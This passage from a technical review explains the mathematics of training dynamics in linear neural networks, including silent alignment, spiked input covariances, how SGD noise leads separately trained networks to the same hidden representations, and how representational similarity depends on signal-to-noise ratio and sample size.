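The sum is zero only if D is diagonal. Otherwise, each learned mode affects the weights of every mode whose input is correlated with its own, so the modes do not stay separate. Correlations over time produce similar cross terms in linear recurrent networks. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that when the recurrent weight is positive, positively correlated inputs make remembering harder than uncorrelated inputs do.

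It may seem that one could whiten the inputs on paper, solve the equations, and transform the answer back. With Ŵ1 = W1Σx^(1/2) and Σ̂yx = ΣyxΣx^(−1/2), the error does take its whitened form, which *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes as the squared distance to a single target matrix. But gradient flow becomes

τ dŴ1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σ̂yx − W2Ŵ1)Σx

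τ dW2/dt = (Σ̂yx − W2Ŵ1)Ŵ1ᵀ.

The extra Σx in the first line gives the first layer a different learning rate in each input direction. The network descends the same error surface as it would with whitened inputs, but along a different path.

No closed-form solution is known for the training dynamics under general input covariances. Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models*, solved a broad class of two-layer problems exactly, without requiring small or balanced starting weights. According to Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, that work suggests that exact solutions for general input covariances are intractable. Researchers have instead studied small departures from the solvable case, the points where training can come to rest, or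 particular covariances.

### Silent alignment

If a network has whitened inputs, a single output and small initial weights, its representation reaches its final shape before its error falls noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They asked whether a network that learns richly, meaning its neural tangent kernel changes during training, can still end up computing a function that a fixed kernel would have produced.

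With one output, the tangent kernel of a two-layer linear network reduces to

K(x, x′) = xᵀ(W1ᵀW1 + ‖W2‖²I)x′.

Suppose that Σx = I and the target is y = β·x, where β has length s and direction e. While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and gradient flow is approximately linear:

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀβᵀ, τ dW2/dt = βᵀW1ᵀ.

The two layers amplify each other along e. The part of the kernel they build has the shape I + eeᵀ and grows like cosh(2st/τ), reaching 27 times its initial value by t = 2τ/s. It becomes much larger than the random starting kernel in a time on the order of τ/s, regardless of how small the starting weights are.

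The error falls much later. If the starting weights have size ε, the output becomes appreciable at about (τ/2s) ln(s/ε²). With s = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this is about 9τ, while the alignment takes only one or two τ. From then on the kernel keeps its shape and grows until it reaches

K∞(x, x′) = s xᵀ(I + eeᵀ)x′.

It is twice as strong along the target direction as along any other.

To see why growth in scale alone leads to a fixed-kernel solution, consider how the prediction for an input x changes during training:

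df(x)/dt ∝ Σₙ K(x, xₙ)(yₙ − f(xₙ)).

If K equals K∞ times a factor g(t), this factor only changes the speed of learning. The network passes through the same functions as it would with the constant kernel K∞, and it ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK∞⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, K∞ is here the table of kernel values between the training inputs, and y lists the targets. (If the table has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse takes its place.) This is kernel regression, which predicts a new output from the training targets according to how similar the inputs are. The changes in the kernel's shape during the early phase hardly affect the outcome, because the kernel is then too small to move the predictions.

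Atanasov and colleagues extended the analysis to deeper networks. With L weight matrices, the final kernel is L times as strong along the target as along other directions, and a higher learning rate in the first layer increases this factor. But for L of at least 3, the time to align and the time to fit both grow as ε^(−(L−2)), so smaller starting weights no longer separate the two. In simulations with three matrices, 30 inputs and 50 hidden units, alignment still came first.

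With several outputs, every mode has to align before the network learns the strongest one. This requires small starting weights and mode strengths that do not differ too much. Even then, only the directions settle early, and the relative sizes of the modes keep changing as the network learns them one after another, as in the whitened running example.

### Why unequal variances force a second turn

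When the input variances are unequal, small weights grow along c = Σxβ, so the kernel first strengthens along c rather than β. By the end of training, the first layer must point along β. Atanasov and colleagues show that the final kernel has the same form as with whitened inputs, so its strong direction has to turn from c to β. This turn cannot be silent, meaning it cannot happen before the error starts to fall. The weights keep growing along c while the output is close to zero, and once the output is large enough to turn them, the error is already falling.

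In the single-output version of the running example, c = (4, 3) lies at 37 degrees from the first axis and β = (1, 3) at 72 degrees. In a numerical solution starting from very small weights, most of the turn happens late. The first layer points at 43 degrees when half of the error is gone and at 60 degrees when 90% is gone, so the last third of the turn happens while the final tenth of the error is removed.

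The late turn from c to β reverses some of the hidden similarities. With one output and small starting weights, the whole hidden layer responds to a single combination of the inputs. Along c, inputs A = (2, 1) and B = (2, −1) produce activities in the ratio 11:5, so the hidden layer represents them as similar. Along β the ratio is 5:−1, so it represents them as opposites. B's activity changes sign relative to A's only when about 94% of the error is gone. Two networks with almost the same error could therefore differ in whether they represent A and B as similar or opposite, just because one had trained slightly longer. Whitened inputs would prevent this because c and β would coincide.

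The turn also means that the kernel changes shape while the predictions are changing, so the argument for kernel regression no longer holds. Its conclusion is still true for a linear network. The network ends at the smallest linear map that fits the data, and kernel regression with K∞ selects the same map, because strengthening the kernel along β does not change which fit is selected.

In linear networks, the agreement with kernel regression is weak evidence for silent alignment, because regression with the plain inner product xᵀx′, which reflects no learning, would give the same function. Different kernels can give different functions in nonlinear networks, where Atanasov and colleagues found that regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less well when the input variances were more unequal.

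### One direction of large variance

Atanasov and colleagues identified the early alignment with c and the later turn, but their linear approximation could not describe how the early growth ends or how the turn proceeds. Watanabe and colleagues work out both for a spiked covariance,

Σx = I + ρμμᵀ,

where the unit vector μ is the direction of larger variance and ρ is the size of the spike. The target is a single output β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, and the alignment α = μ·β measures how closely the spike points along the target. The running example is a case of this, with a spike of 3. For the target x1 + 3x2, rescaled to unit length, the alignment is 0.32.

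They reduce the whole network to two numbers. One axis points along c, and the other is perpendicular to it in the plane of c and β. The inputs in the remaining directions are uncorrelated with both axes and with the target, so the weights on them never grow. From small starting weights, the first-layer weights on both axes and the readout weights also stay close to a single direction in the hidden layer. The conservation law then fixes the size of the readout, which leaves only the first-layer strengths p along c and q along the perpendicular axis. With m² = p² + q²,

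τ dp/dt = ‖c‖m − m²(λ1p − νq)

τ dq/dt = m²(νp − λ2q).

Here λ1 and λ2 are the input variances along the two axes, and −ν is the covariance between them. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the full network stays close to this solution throughout training, with an error proportional to the size of the starting weights.

The hidden direction depends on the random initialization, but it does not affect the similarity matrix. Two networks trained on the same data from different small starting weights therefore pass through nearly the same sequence of hidden similarities, though one may leave the initial plateau earlier.

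In the first phase q is negligible, because only p can drive it and its growth is at most of order p³. Setting q = 0 and u = p² gives

τ du/dt = 2u(‖c‖ − λ1u),

which is the equation for shared axes, with ‖c‖ as the mode strength. The network learns along c as if the rest of the problem did not exist, and levels off near u = ‖c‖/λ1. In the second phase the covariance ν makes q grow and turns the first layer towards β. If the spike is absent, parallel to the target or perpendicular to it, ν is zero and there is no second phase. In these cases the inputs and the task share axes.

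The main simulation used 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 examples, with a spike of 20, an alignment of 0.3 and an initial weight scale of 0.00001. Its trajectory closely matched the two-variable equations. For these settings, the formulas give ‖c‖ ≈ 6.4, λ1 ≈ 20.6, λ2 ≈ 1.4 and ν ≈ 3.0. The vector c lies only 9 degrees from the spike, while the target lies 73 degrees from it. The first layer therefore first follows the inputs' dominant direction and later has to turn 64 degrees to align with the target.

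The first phase lasts about

(τ/2‖c‖) ln(‖c‖/(λ1ε²)),

or 1.7τ in this simulation, and removes about 70% of the error. For the second phase, Watanabe and colleagues derive an upper bound that is proportional to τ/λ2 and also depends on ν/λ2. It holds as long as p stays above its final value, as it should here, since p falls from about 0.56 to 0.44 during the turn. The bound is about 4.2τ for q to reach 95% of its final value. Most of the training time therefore goes into turning the representation, after most of the error has disappeared.

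A larger spike or stronger alignment increases ‖c‖ and shortens the first phase. Stronger alignment also lowers λ2, which slows the second phase. In the simulations, the error relative to the output variance nevertheless stayed lower throughout training when the spike was larger or better aligned. The two phases were hard to tell apart when the spike was small or the alignment weak. They also overlap in the running example, where the turn starts before growth along c levels off.

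The analysis covers two-layer networks with one output, small starting weights and effectively unlimited data. Natural data usually have many directions of large variance, often with variances that fall off as a power law. Watanabe and colleagues leave such data to future work.

### How the spike affects generalisation

With fewer examples than input dimensions, many linear maps fit the data perfectly, and gradient flow from small weights ends close to the smallest one. Watanabe and colleagues calculate the error of this map on new inputs. As the input dimension d and the number of examples n grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n > 1, the expected squared error approaches

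(1 − 1/γ)[1 − α²(1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²)].

They divide this by the output variance, 1 + ρα², and conclude that a large, well-aligned spike greatly improves generalisation. Simulations with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units agreed closely with the formula. For three input dimensions per example and a spike of 20, it gives:

| Alignment α | Squared error | Output variance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
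| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 21 | 0.01 |

At an alignment of 0.3, the relative error falls mostly because the squared error is divided by a larger output variance. The spike nearly triples that variance, and the network predicts the added part well, but the squared error falls by only 6%. A weak spike can even increase the squared error. When γ is 3, any spike smaller than 3 does this unless it is perpendicular to the target. The relative error still falls, because the output variance grows faster than the squared error.

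The formula depends only on the function the network computes. A single weight matrix trained from zero, with no hidden layer, would reach the same map and make the same errors.

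## How noise in stochastic gradient descent selects one representation

Gradient flow never changes the imbalance between two layers, so the initial weights can affect the final representation. But most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps of finite size and estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. These steps slowly change the imbalance until the gradients of the two layers are equally noisy. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that in deep linear networks this condition determines every hidden layer up to rotation and scale. Two networks can therefore learn the same representation even if they receive the inputs in different forms. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) first gave a more condensed version of the proof, along with experiments.

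### Two views of the same data

Both networks learn from the same underlying inputs x, but network A receives ZAx and network B receives ZBx, where ZA and ZB are invertible matrices. The two views stand in for different kinds of data about the same things, such as images and captions. The targets are the same for both networks:

y = W*x + ε.

Here W* is the target map and ε is label noise with mean zero and covariance Σε. The noise is independent of the input and affects every output direction. Each network computes

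ŷ = Mout WL···W1 Min Zx,

where Z is its own view. Only the W matrices learn. The invertible matrices Min and Mout stay fixed and represent the parts of a larger network before and after the trainable layers. The two networks may differ in these matrices, in depth and in width, as long as no layer is narrower than the rank of W*.

By the theorem, every hidden layer of A has the same similarity matrix as every hidden layer of B, up to a positive factor, at any global minimum of the loss that SGD effectively minimises. The CKA between any two of these layers is therefore 1. Almost no other point on the solution manifold has this property.

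### The penalty implicit in finite steps

Let ℓ be the error on one batch and η the learning rate. One SGD step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ. Gradient flow on another function φ, run for a time η, moves them by

−η∇φ + (η²/2)∇²φ∇φ,

up to terms of order η³. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the way. The two movements agree if

φ = ℓ + (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖²,

since the gradient of ‖∇ℓ‖² is 2∇²ℓ∇ℓ. Averaging φ over batches gives the ordinary error plus η/4 times the expected squared gradient norm. Ziyin and his co-authors call this the entropic loss, by analogy with forces in thermodynamics that come from random motion and not from energy.

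The theorem takes the limit of small η, where the extra term only determines which global minimum of the ordinary error is selected. The average gradient is zero at such a minimum, so the extra term measures how much the gradient varies from batch to batch.

An experiment with the image classifier ResNet-18 is consistent with such a penalty. When Ziyin and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 passes through the data, the gradients grew, as expected if the high learning rate had been keeping them small.

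### Equal noise in adjacent layers

To see which minimum the extra term prefers, take a single hidden unit, multiply its incoming weights by e^λ and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. The network's function stays the same, but the gradient of the incoming weights shrinks by e^λ and that of the outgoing weights grows by e^λ. If their squared norms initially average a and b, the total becomes

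a e^(−2λ) + b e^(2λ).

This has a single minimum, at e^(4λ) = a/b, where the two terms are equal. The ordinary error does not depend on λ, so even a tiny penalty determines λ.

Ziyin and Chuang apply the same argument to stretches along any hidden direction. If G1 and G2 are the batch gradients of two adjacent layers W1 and W2, and ⟨·⟩ is an average over batches, the condition becomes

⟨G1G1ᵀ⟩ = ⟨G2ᵀG2⟩.

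One can also reach this condition without the entropic loss. A single SGD step changes the imbalance W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ by exactly

η²(G2ᵀG2 − G1G1ᵀ),

because the terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow. The imbalance therefore drifts until the two averages are equal. The drift corrects itself. If the first layer has the noisier gradients, the steps enlarge it relative to the second. The hidden activity then grows, which makes the second layer's gradients noisier. Noise can still rotate the hidden layer at random, but rotations do not affect the similarity matrix.

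This agreement is reassuring because the theorem describes the minima of the entropic loss but does not prove that SGD converges to them. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that it may be possible to prove convergence using stochastic differential equations.

### Solving for the representation

Let h be the activity of a hidden layer and g the backward signal there, meaning the derivative of the error with respect to h. Let h₋ be the activity one layer earlier and g₊ the backward signal one layer later. For a single example, the chain rule gives G1 = gh₋ᵀ and G2 = g₊hᵀ, so the condition is

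⟨‖h₋‖² ggᵀ⟩ = ⟨‖g₊‖² hhᵀ⟩.

At a global minimum, the residual y − ŷ is the label noise ε. The backward signals depend only on ε, and the activities depend only on x. Since x and ε are independent, each average splits into a product. The hidden activity and the backward signal therefore have the same covariance up to scale. A larger batch divides both sides by the same number, so the batch size does not affect the result.

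Write h = Fx, where F includes the view, Min and all the layers up to h, and let R be the map from h to the output. Then RF = W*, and the balance condition becomes

FΣxFᵀ = c RᵀΣεR

for some positive number c. Now set F̄ = F√Σx and R̄ = √ΣεR. The two requirements simplify to

R̄F̄ = √Σε W*√Σx and F̄F̄ᵀ = c R̄ᵀR̄.

These are the equations of a balanced two-layer network, apart from the factor c. If USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of √Σε W*√Σx, the square-root argument for balanced weights therefore gives F̄ᵀF̄ = √c VSVᵀ. Since h = F̄Σx^(−1/2)x, the inner product of the hidden activities for two underlying inputs is

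h(x)·h(x′) = √c xᵀΣx^(−1/2) VSVᵀ Σx^(−1/2)x′.

Apart from the scale √c, the right-hand side depends only on Σx, Σε and W*, which both networks share, and not on the views, the fixed matrices, the depth or the position of the layer. The hidden variances are proportional to the singular values in S.

All the hidden layers of one network must then match each other, so each matrix between them can only rotate the representation and change its scale. Any other transformation happens in the first and last trainable matrices. Ziyin and colleagues also derive the scale factors and find that the middle matrices all have the same norm.

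### The running example on two views

Let network A receive the original inputs and network B the whitened ones, so that ZA = I and ZB = diag(1/2, 1). The targets in this example contain no noise, so the gradient for every training sample would be zero at the minimum and nothing would select a solution. We therefore assume that each output has independent noise of variance σ².

With two weight matrices, a small penalty on squared weights leads to the minimum weight-norm solution. Its hidden variances have a ratio of 4:3 on the original view and 2:3 on the whitened one, so the CKA between the two networks is 0.94. With SGD noise, the relevant matrix is

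√Σε W*√Σx = σ diag(1, 3) diag(2, 1) = σ diag(2, 3),

which gives a ratio of 2:3 on both views. The hidden variances themselves are about 3.16 and 4.74 on the original view, and 2 and 3 on the whitened one. The networks differ in scale, and their CKA is 1.

Deeper networks show the contrast more clearly. With four weight matrices, the ratios are:

| Layer | Weight decay, original view | Weight decay, whitened view | SGD noise, either view |
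|---|---|---|---|
| After W1 | 1:0.43 | 1:1.22 | 1:1.5 |
| After W2 | 1:0.75 | 1:1.5 | 1:1.5 |
| After W3 | 1:1.30 | 1:1.84 | 1:1.5 |

Under weight decay, the representation changes gradually across the layers from the input's similarities to the output's, while under SGD noise it reaches its final form after the first weight matrix.

The ratio of 2:3 is also that of the minimum representation-norm solution, and for two layers with equal, independent label noise this is no coincidence. If the error is half the squared residual, the gradients at a minimum are −W2ᵀεxᵀ and −εhᵀ. Their expected squared norms add up to

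σ²[tr(Σx)‖W2‖² + No tr(W1ΣxW1ᵀ)],

where Σx is the covariance of the inputs that the network receives. This is the same bracket as in the error that equal noise in every weight would add. SGD with equal label noise therefore prefers the solution that is most robust to weight noise, whose similarity matrix is proportional to the minimum representation-norm one, ONOᵀ.

Braun and colleagues suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent might lead to task-specific representations. In this special case it does, and the representations belong to the minimum representation-norm family.

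### What remains of the input covariance

The first layer whitens the inputs through the outer factors Σx^(−1/2), then stretches them again by √S along the task's directions. S and V come from √Σε W*√Σx, which still contains the covariance of x, so Ziyin and Chuang's formula only partly supports their remark that the first layer makes the representation independent of that covariance, "in effect whitening the data".

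In the running example, suppose the variance of the first coordinate rises from 4 to 9 while the target map stays at diag(1, 3). The relevant matrix becomes σ diag(3, 3), and the hidden ratio changes from 2:3 to 1:1, so the first layer does not remove the covariance. The theorem establishes that re-encoding the inputs has no effect as long as the targets stay the same. Halving the first coordinate and doubling its weight in the task is a re-encoding of this kind, but increasing the variance of the underlying quantity changes the data, because the targets then vary more too.

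The representation also depends on the noise. If the two outputs have noise with standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the hidden ratio is 2σ1:3σ2. When the noise levels start equal, doubling σ1 changes the ratio from 2:3 to 4:3, so the noisier output gets more of the hidden variance. If one output has no noise, no solution is best, because the hidden variance for that output can shrink towards zero while its readout weights grow without limit. The theorem excludes this case by requiring noise in every output direction.

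### Weight decay, gradient flow and the order of two limits

Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break the alignment, beginning with weight decay. Their theorem needs it to be absent, but most training uses some. Ziyin and colleagues give the balance when both forces act. With a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of squared weights, it is

η⟨G2ᵀG2 − G1G1ᵀ⟩ = 2γ(W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ).

In a two-layer network whose inputs and task share axes, as in the running example, one can solve this for each direction separately. If both forces are weak enough for the fit to stay nearly exact, a direction with input variance λ and multiplier s has a hidden variance proportional to

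λs/√(2 + Noκλ), where κ = ησ²/(Bγ)

and B is the batch size. When κ is small, this is the weight-norm result λs, and when κ is large, it is proportional to the representation-norm result √λ·s.

With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the hidden ratio on the original view is 4:3.1, so weight decay almost entirely determines the ratio. Adding 998 outputs that contain only noise would bring it close to 2:3, because the readout's gradients would be much noisier. Whether weight decay or gradient noise has more influence in typical training therefore depends on the size of the problem as well as the settings.

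Gradient flow breaks alignment because it conserves the imbalance. Even from very small weights, the two views lead to different minimum weight-norm solutions.

SGD with a small learning rate initially behaves like gradient flow but later departs from it. In the running example, a network on the original view that starts from small weights first reaches a ratio near 4:3. Without weight decay, noise then moves the ratio towards 2:3. Taking the learning rate to zero before the training time goes to infinity leaves the ratio at 4:3, while taking the limits in the opposite order gives 2:3. The network computes the same function in both limits, and only the hidden layer differs.

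Ziyin and Chuang argue that the second order is closer to practice, and that theories based on gradient flow may have a fundamental problem. But real training stops after a finite number of steps, and the drift is slow. For n whitened inputs and n equally noisy outputs, the imbalance falls by a factor of e every

B/(nη²σ²)

steps. With the settings above, that is 16 million steps for two inputs and outputs, and 32,000 for a thousand. A small network may never show the effect that a large one shows within an ordinary training run.

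### Different targets, missing features and incomplete learning

Unlike transforming the inputs, transforming the targets can make the two networks' hidden representations less similar. Suppose network B predicts the second output of the running example in units three times as large, so its values are a third as large. The target map becomes diag(1, 1), and the noise in the second output also falls to a third. The relevant matrix is now proportional to diag(2, 1/3), and the hidden ratio changes from 2:3 to 6:1. The CKA with network A drops to 0.68, although both networks have learned the same relationship between inputs and outputs, expressed in different units. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings of the targets always leave the similarity unchanged.

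Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment has yet confirmed this prediction. The prediction limits what the theorem can explain about image and language models, which differ in their outputs as well as their inputs.

Features that only one network receives can also break the alignment if the targets depend on them. If network B never received the first coordinate, its hidden layer would represent only the second, and its CKA with network A would be 3/√13, or about 0.83. The part of the target that B could not predict would act as extra label noise.

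A network stuck at a saddle point has the same problem because it has learned only some of the task's modes, and so does a network that is too narrow. With a single hidden unit, network B could learn only the second direction, which accounts for more of the output variance, and the score would again be 0.83. Ziyin and colleagues give a general formula for narrow networks that keep the strongest modes, in which the alignment is the square root of the retained share of the total squared singular values.

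### Solutions too sharp to reach

Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the error in some direction exceeds about 2/η. During training, the curvature often rises to this limit and stays there, a phenomenon known as the edge of stability. SGD cannot settle at the aligned solution if the curvature there exceeds this limit.

For a two-layer network, the total curvature is proportional to the bracket in the gradient-noise formula above. SGD therefore finds the flattest solution when the label noise is equal across outputs, but it can find a much sharper one when the noise is unequal. For example, suppose a network must copy two whitened inputs, and the noise variances in its two outputs are 1 and 0.0001. By Ziyin and colleagues' formula, the total curvature at the selected solution is about 18 times the minimum.

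They tested this on a linear network with two inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs, trained for 40,000 steps at various learning rates and noise ratios. The solutions became sharper as the noise became less equal, and training reached the stability limit close to where the theory predicted. In their account, the force that aligns representations can also sharpen the solution, until instability prevents further sharpening.

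### Residuals that depend on the input

The proof splits the averages into products because the residual is independent of the input. In a footnote, Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that alignment fails in general without this independence. This is because the left-hand side of the two-layer balance condition weights each example's residual by the squared length of the network's input, a length that depends on the view. The weighting changes only the overall scale when the noise is independent of the input, but otherwise it can change the apparent shape of the noise.

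In the running example, suppose that noise affects only the first output for the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and only the second output for the other two, with the same variance. All four inputs are equally long in the original and whitened views, so both still give a hidden ratio of 2:3. A third view adds the second coordinate to the first. The squared lengths become 10 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so noise in the first output counts five times as much as noise in the second. The hidden ratio becomes 2√5:3, or about 4.5:3, and the CKA with the other networks falls to 0.92.

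Real classification data almost certainly violate the condition, because some images are more ambiguous than others. How much this lowers the score depends on how strongly the residuals vary with the input. In this example, even an extreme dependence lowers it only moderately.

### Experiments on alignment across views

Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks with 128 units per hidden layer on handwritten digits, multiplying the second network's inputs by a random matrix. They report that every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a tanh nonlinearity. Alignment with the raw inputs was much weaker, which makes it unlikely that the networks had simply preserved a shared input structure.

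However, the experiment tests the theorem only indirectly. The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and for only five passes through the data. The theorem assumes a single step size, and the selection it describes is slow at low learning rates. Another mechanism may therefore have produced some of the alignment.

A second set of experiments used random Gaussian inputs and targets from a fixed two-layer nonlinear network. The learners were linear or nonlinear networks trained with SGD or Adam. In each case, alignment across views depended little on batch size and disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts. In the nonlinear networks trained with SGD, alignment also rose as the gradient-noise term fell, and was only weakly related to the error. The linear learners could not fit the nonlinear targets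 exactly, so their residuals depended on the input, which suggests that approximate alignment can occur even when the assumptions are partly violated.

They also found positive CKA between the layers of different vision transformers trained on the same photographs. This is weaker evidence because the comparison used 300 images, both models received the same inputs, and a positive score could have many other explanations.

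### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

Part of the balance condition may hold well beyond linear networks. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025) propose that in most layers of a trained network, the activity, the backward signal and the weights come to have the same structure. They call this the Canonical Representation Hypothesis.

For a layer with weight matrix W, the hypothesis concerns three matrices on the input side: the average of hhᵀ, the average of ggᵀ, and WᵀW. On the output side, the three matrices are the corresponding averages and WWᵀ. If the three matrices on each side are proportional, three pairwise relations hold per side, six in all.

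Their derivation does not depend on the error function or the architecture, but it assumes that the squared lengths of the incoming activity and the outgoing backward signal hardly vary between examples, and that training has reached a steady state. Gradient noise expands the representation, weight decay contracts it, and the two effects must cancel. But the derivation yields all six relations only if the average weights and the average of their products both stop changing. Ziyin and colleagues point out that this would require the weight updates to have no variance, which is rarely possible with small batches. They regard this conflict as a main reason the hypothesis fails in some layers.

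If all six relations hold, each matrix is a multiple of a projection, so all the directions the layer represents have equal variance. The deep linear solution does not generally meet this requirement. In the running example, its hidden ratio is 2:3 rather than 1:1. Its middle layers satisfy only the two relations between activity and backward signal, because their weights just rotate the representation.

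The evidence is strongest in the last layers. In a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs with 94% accuracy, all six relations held well in the two final layers, with correlations between the matrices above 0.7 from early in training. When the same architecture was trained without labels, activity and backward signal matched well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones. The researchers restrict their hypothesis to fully connected layers.

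They also trained a six-layer language model with 100 million parameters. Activity matched the backward signal more closely than a layer's initial activity matched its final activity, or than different parts of the same layer matched each other. In the first two layers, the eigenvalues of the two matrices followed power laws with exponents of about 3 and 2. In later layers the exponent was about 1, so the eigenvalues were roughly proportional. The paper predicts such power laws when only some of the six relations hold. But it allows many combinations of relations, with positive exponents from 1/3 to 3, so the exponents alone are a weak test.

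In the fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the match within a layer, but in the experiments across views it destroyed the match between networks. Both results can hold because weight decay can align a layer's activity with its own weights and gradients while still letting the form of the inputs influence what the layer represents. Evidence for the Canonical Representation Hypothesis is therefore not, by itself, evidence that separately trained networks learn the same representations.

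## Networks trained on different samples of noisy data

Two networks trained on separate, limited samples of noisy data learn somewhat different maps, so their hidden layers differ even if they are otherwise trained identically. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculate how large this difference is for two-layer linear networks. Reducing the noise always makes the hidden layers more alike, but adding data can make them less alike, and their similarity drops to zero when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions.

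### One teacher, two samples

The data come from a noisy linear "teacher",

y = w*·x + ε.

The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d. The teacher's weights have variance σw² and the noise ε has variance σε². The noise-free output therefore also has variance σw², and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is σw²/σε². Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had used a similar design to study errors on new data.

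Umar and Laio train two networks on data from the same teacher, but each network has its own n training inputs and its own noise. Each network has 200 input units, 100 hidden units and one output unit. It starts from small random weights and trains on all its examples at once until it converges. Umar and Laio then compare the networks on 10,000 new inputs and average the results over 50 repetitions.

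As in the single-output version of the running example, every hidden unit responds to the same combination of the inputs. After training, this combination is the network's output up to scale. Comparing the hidden layers of two networks with learned maps ŵa and ŵb therefore only requires the correlation ρ between ŵa·x and ŵb·x on new inputs. For the inputs used here, ρ is the cosine of the angle between ŵa and ŵb, and CKA is ρ².

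### Conditional copula entropy

Umar and Laio use a measure based on neighbours, because they also want to compare nonlinear networks, whose representations may be curved. For each test input, they find its nearest neighbour in hidden layer A and note how that neighbour ranks by distance in hidden layer B. If the layers are unrelated, every rank is equally likely. Conditional copula entropy, or CCE, measures how far the distribution of ranks is from uniform. It is zero for unrelated layers and grows without limit as the layers approach perfect agreement. ("Copula" refers to the conversion of distances into ranks.)

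Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, derived a formula for two one-dimensional Gaussian representations. Suppose that two inputs almost coincide in A. Their difference in B then has only 1 − ρ² times its usual variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the distances with and without this knowledge is

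CCE = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

In these linear networks, CCE always increases with CKA, so the two measures rank pairs of networks identically. But CCE is very insensitive to weak similarity because it is about ρ⁴/4 when ρ is small. Correlations ρ of 0.17, 0.5 and 0.8 give CCE values of about 0.0002, 0.02 and 0.19.

### Noise divided by eigenvalues

Suppose first that there are more examples than input dimensions. Let v be an eigenvector of XXᵀ, which is n times the sample covariance, and let λ be its eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is the sum of (v·x)² over the training inputs. Least squares estimates the teacher's weight along v as

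v·ŵ = v·w* + Σ(v·x)ε/λ.

The sum of (v·x)ε has variance λσε², and dividing by λ leaves an error of variance σε²/λ. If the sample varies little along v, λ is small and fitting the noise produces a large error in that direction. The other network is trained on different noise, so the two networks' errors are unrelated, and any agreement between the networks comes only from the teacher's weights.

On average, then, the inner product of the two maps is dσw², and the squared length of each is dσw² plus the sum of σε²/λ over all directions. For large random samples the average of 1/λ approaches 1/(α − 1), where α = n/d. Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives

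ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1.

With fewer examples than dimensions, d − n of the eigenvalues are zero. The network's weights along the corresponding eigenvectors stay at their small initial values, so it recovers only the part of w* that lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by its inputs. The average of 1/λ over the remaining directions is 1/(1 − α), so the squared length of each map averages n(σw² + σε²/(1 − α)).

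The two networks' inputs span different spaces. Two random n-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space share on average a fraction α of their directions, in the sense that projecting onto one and then the other retains nασw² of the teacher's map. Therefore

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

If the signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is about 0.17 at α = 0.5, zero at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 5.

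### The dip at the interpolation threshold

The point α = 1 is the interpolation threshold, below which the network can fit every noisy target exactly. In large samples, the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. The smallest is about 1.5 at α = 5 and 0.17 at α = 2. At α = 1 the range extends down to zero, and a few directions with tiny eigenvalues contain so much fitted noise that they dominate both maps.

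Below the threshold, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises again, so noise does less damage, but the networks also have fewer directions in common. Together, these effects limit the correlation to a peak of 0.17 near α = 0.59 when the SNR is 1. Reducing the noise narrows the dip but does not remove it. At an SNR of 100, the correlation is 0.82 at α = 0.9 and 0.91 at α = 1.1, but it falls to zero between them. Umar and Laio also found a dip in nonlinear networks.

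### Accuracy and agreement

The error on new data peaks at the same threshold, but Umar and Laio argue that accuracy and agreement between networks can vary separately. Above the threshold, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is σε²/(α − 1), which does not depend on the strength of the signal. With σε² = 1 and α = 2, this error is 1 whether the teacher has σw² = 1 or σw² = 5, but the correlation between networks is 0.5 for the first teacher and 0.83 for the second.

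This example depends on measuring error in absolute units. The two errors are 1 and 0.2 relative to the variance of the signal. If e is the relative error, the formula for α > 1 becomes ρ = 1/(1 + e), so relative error alone determines agreement.

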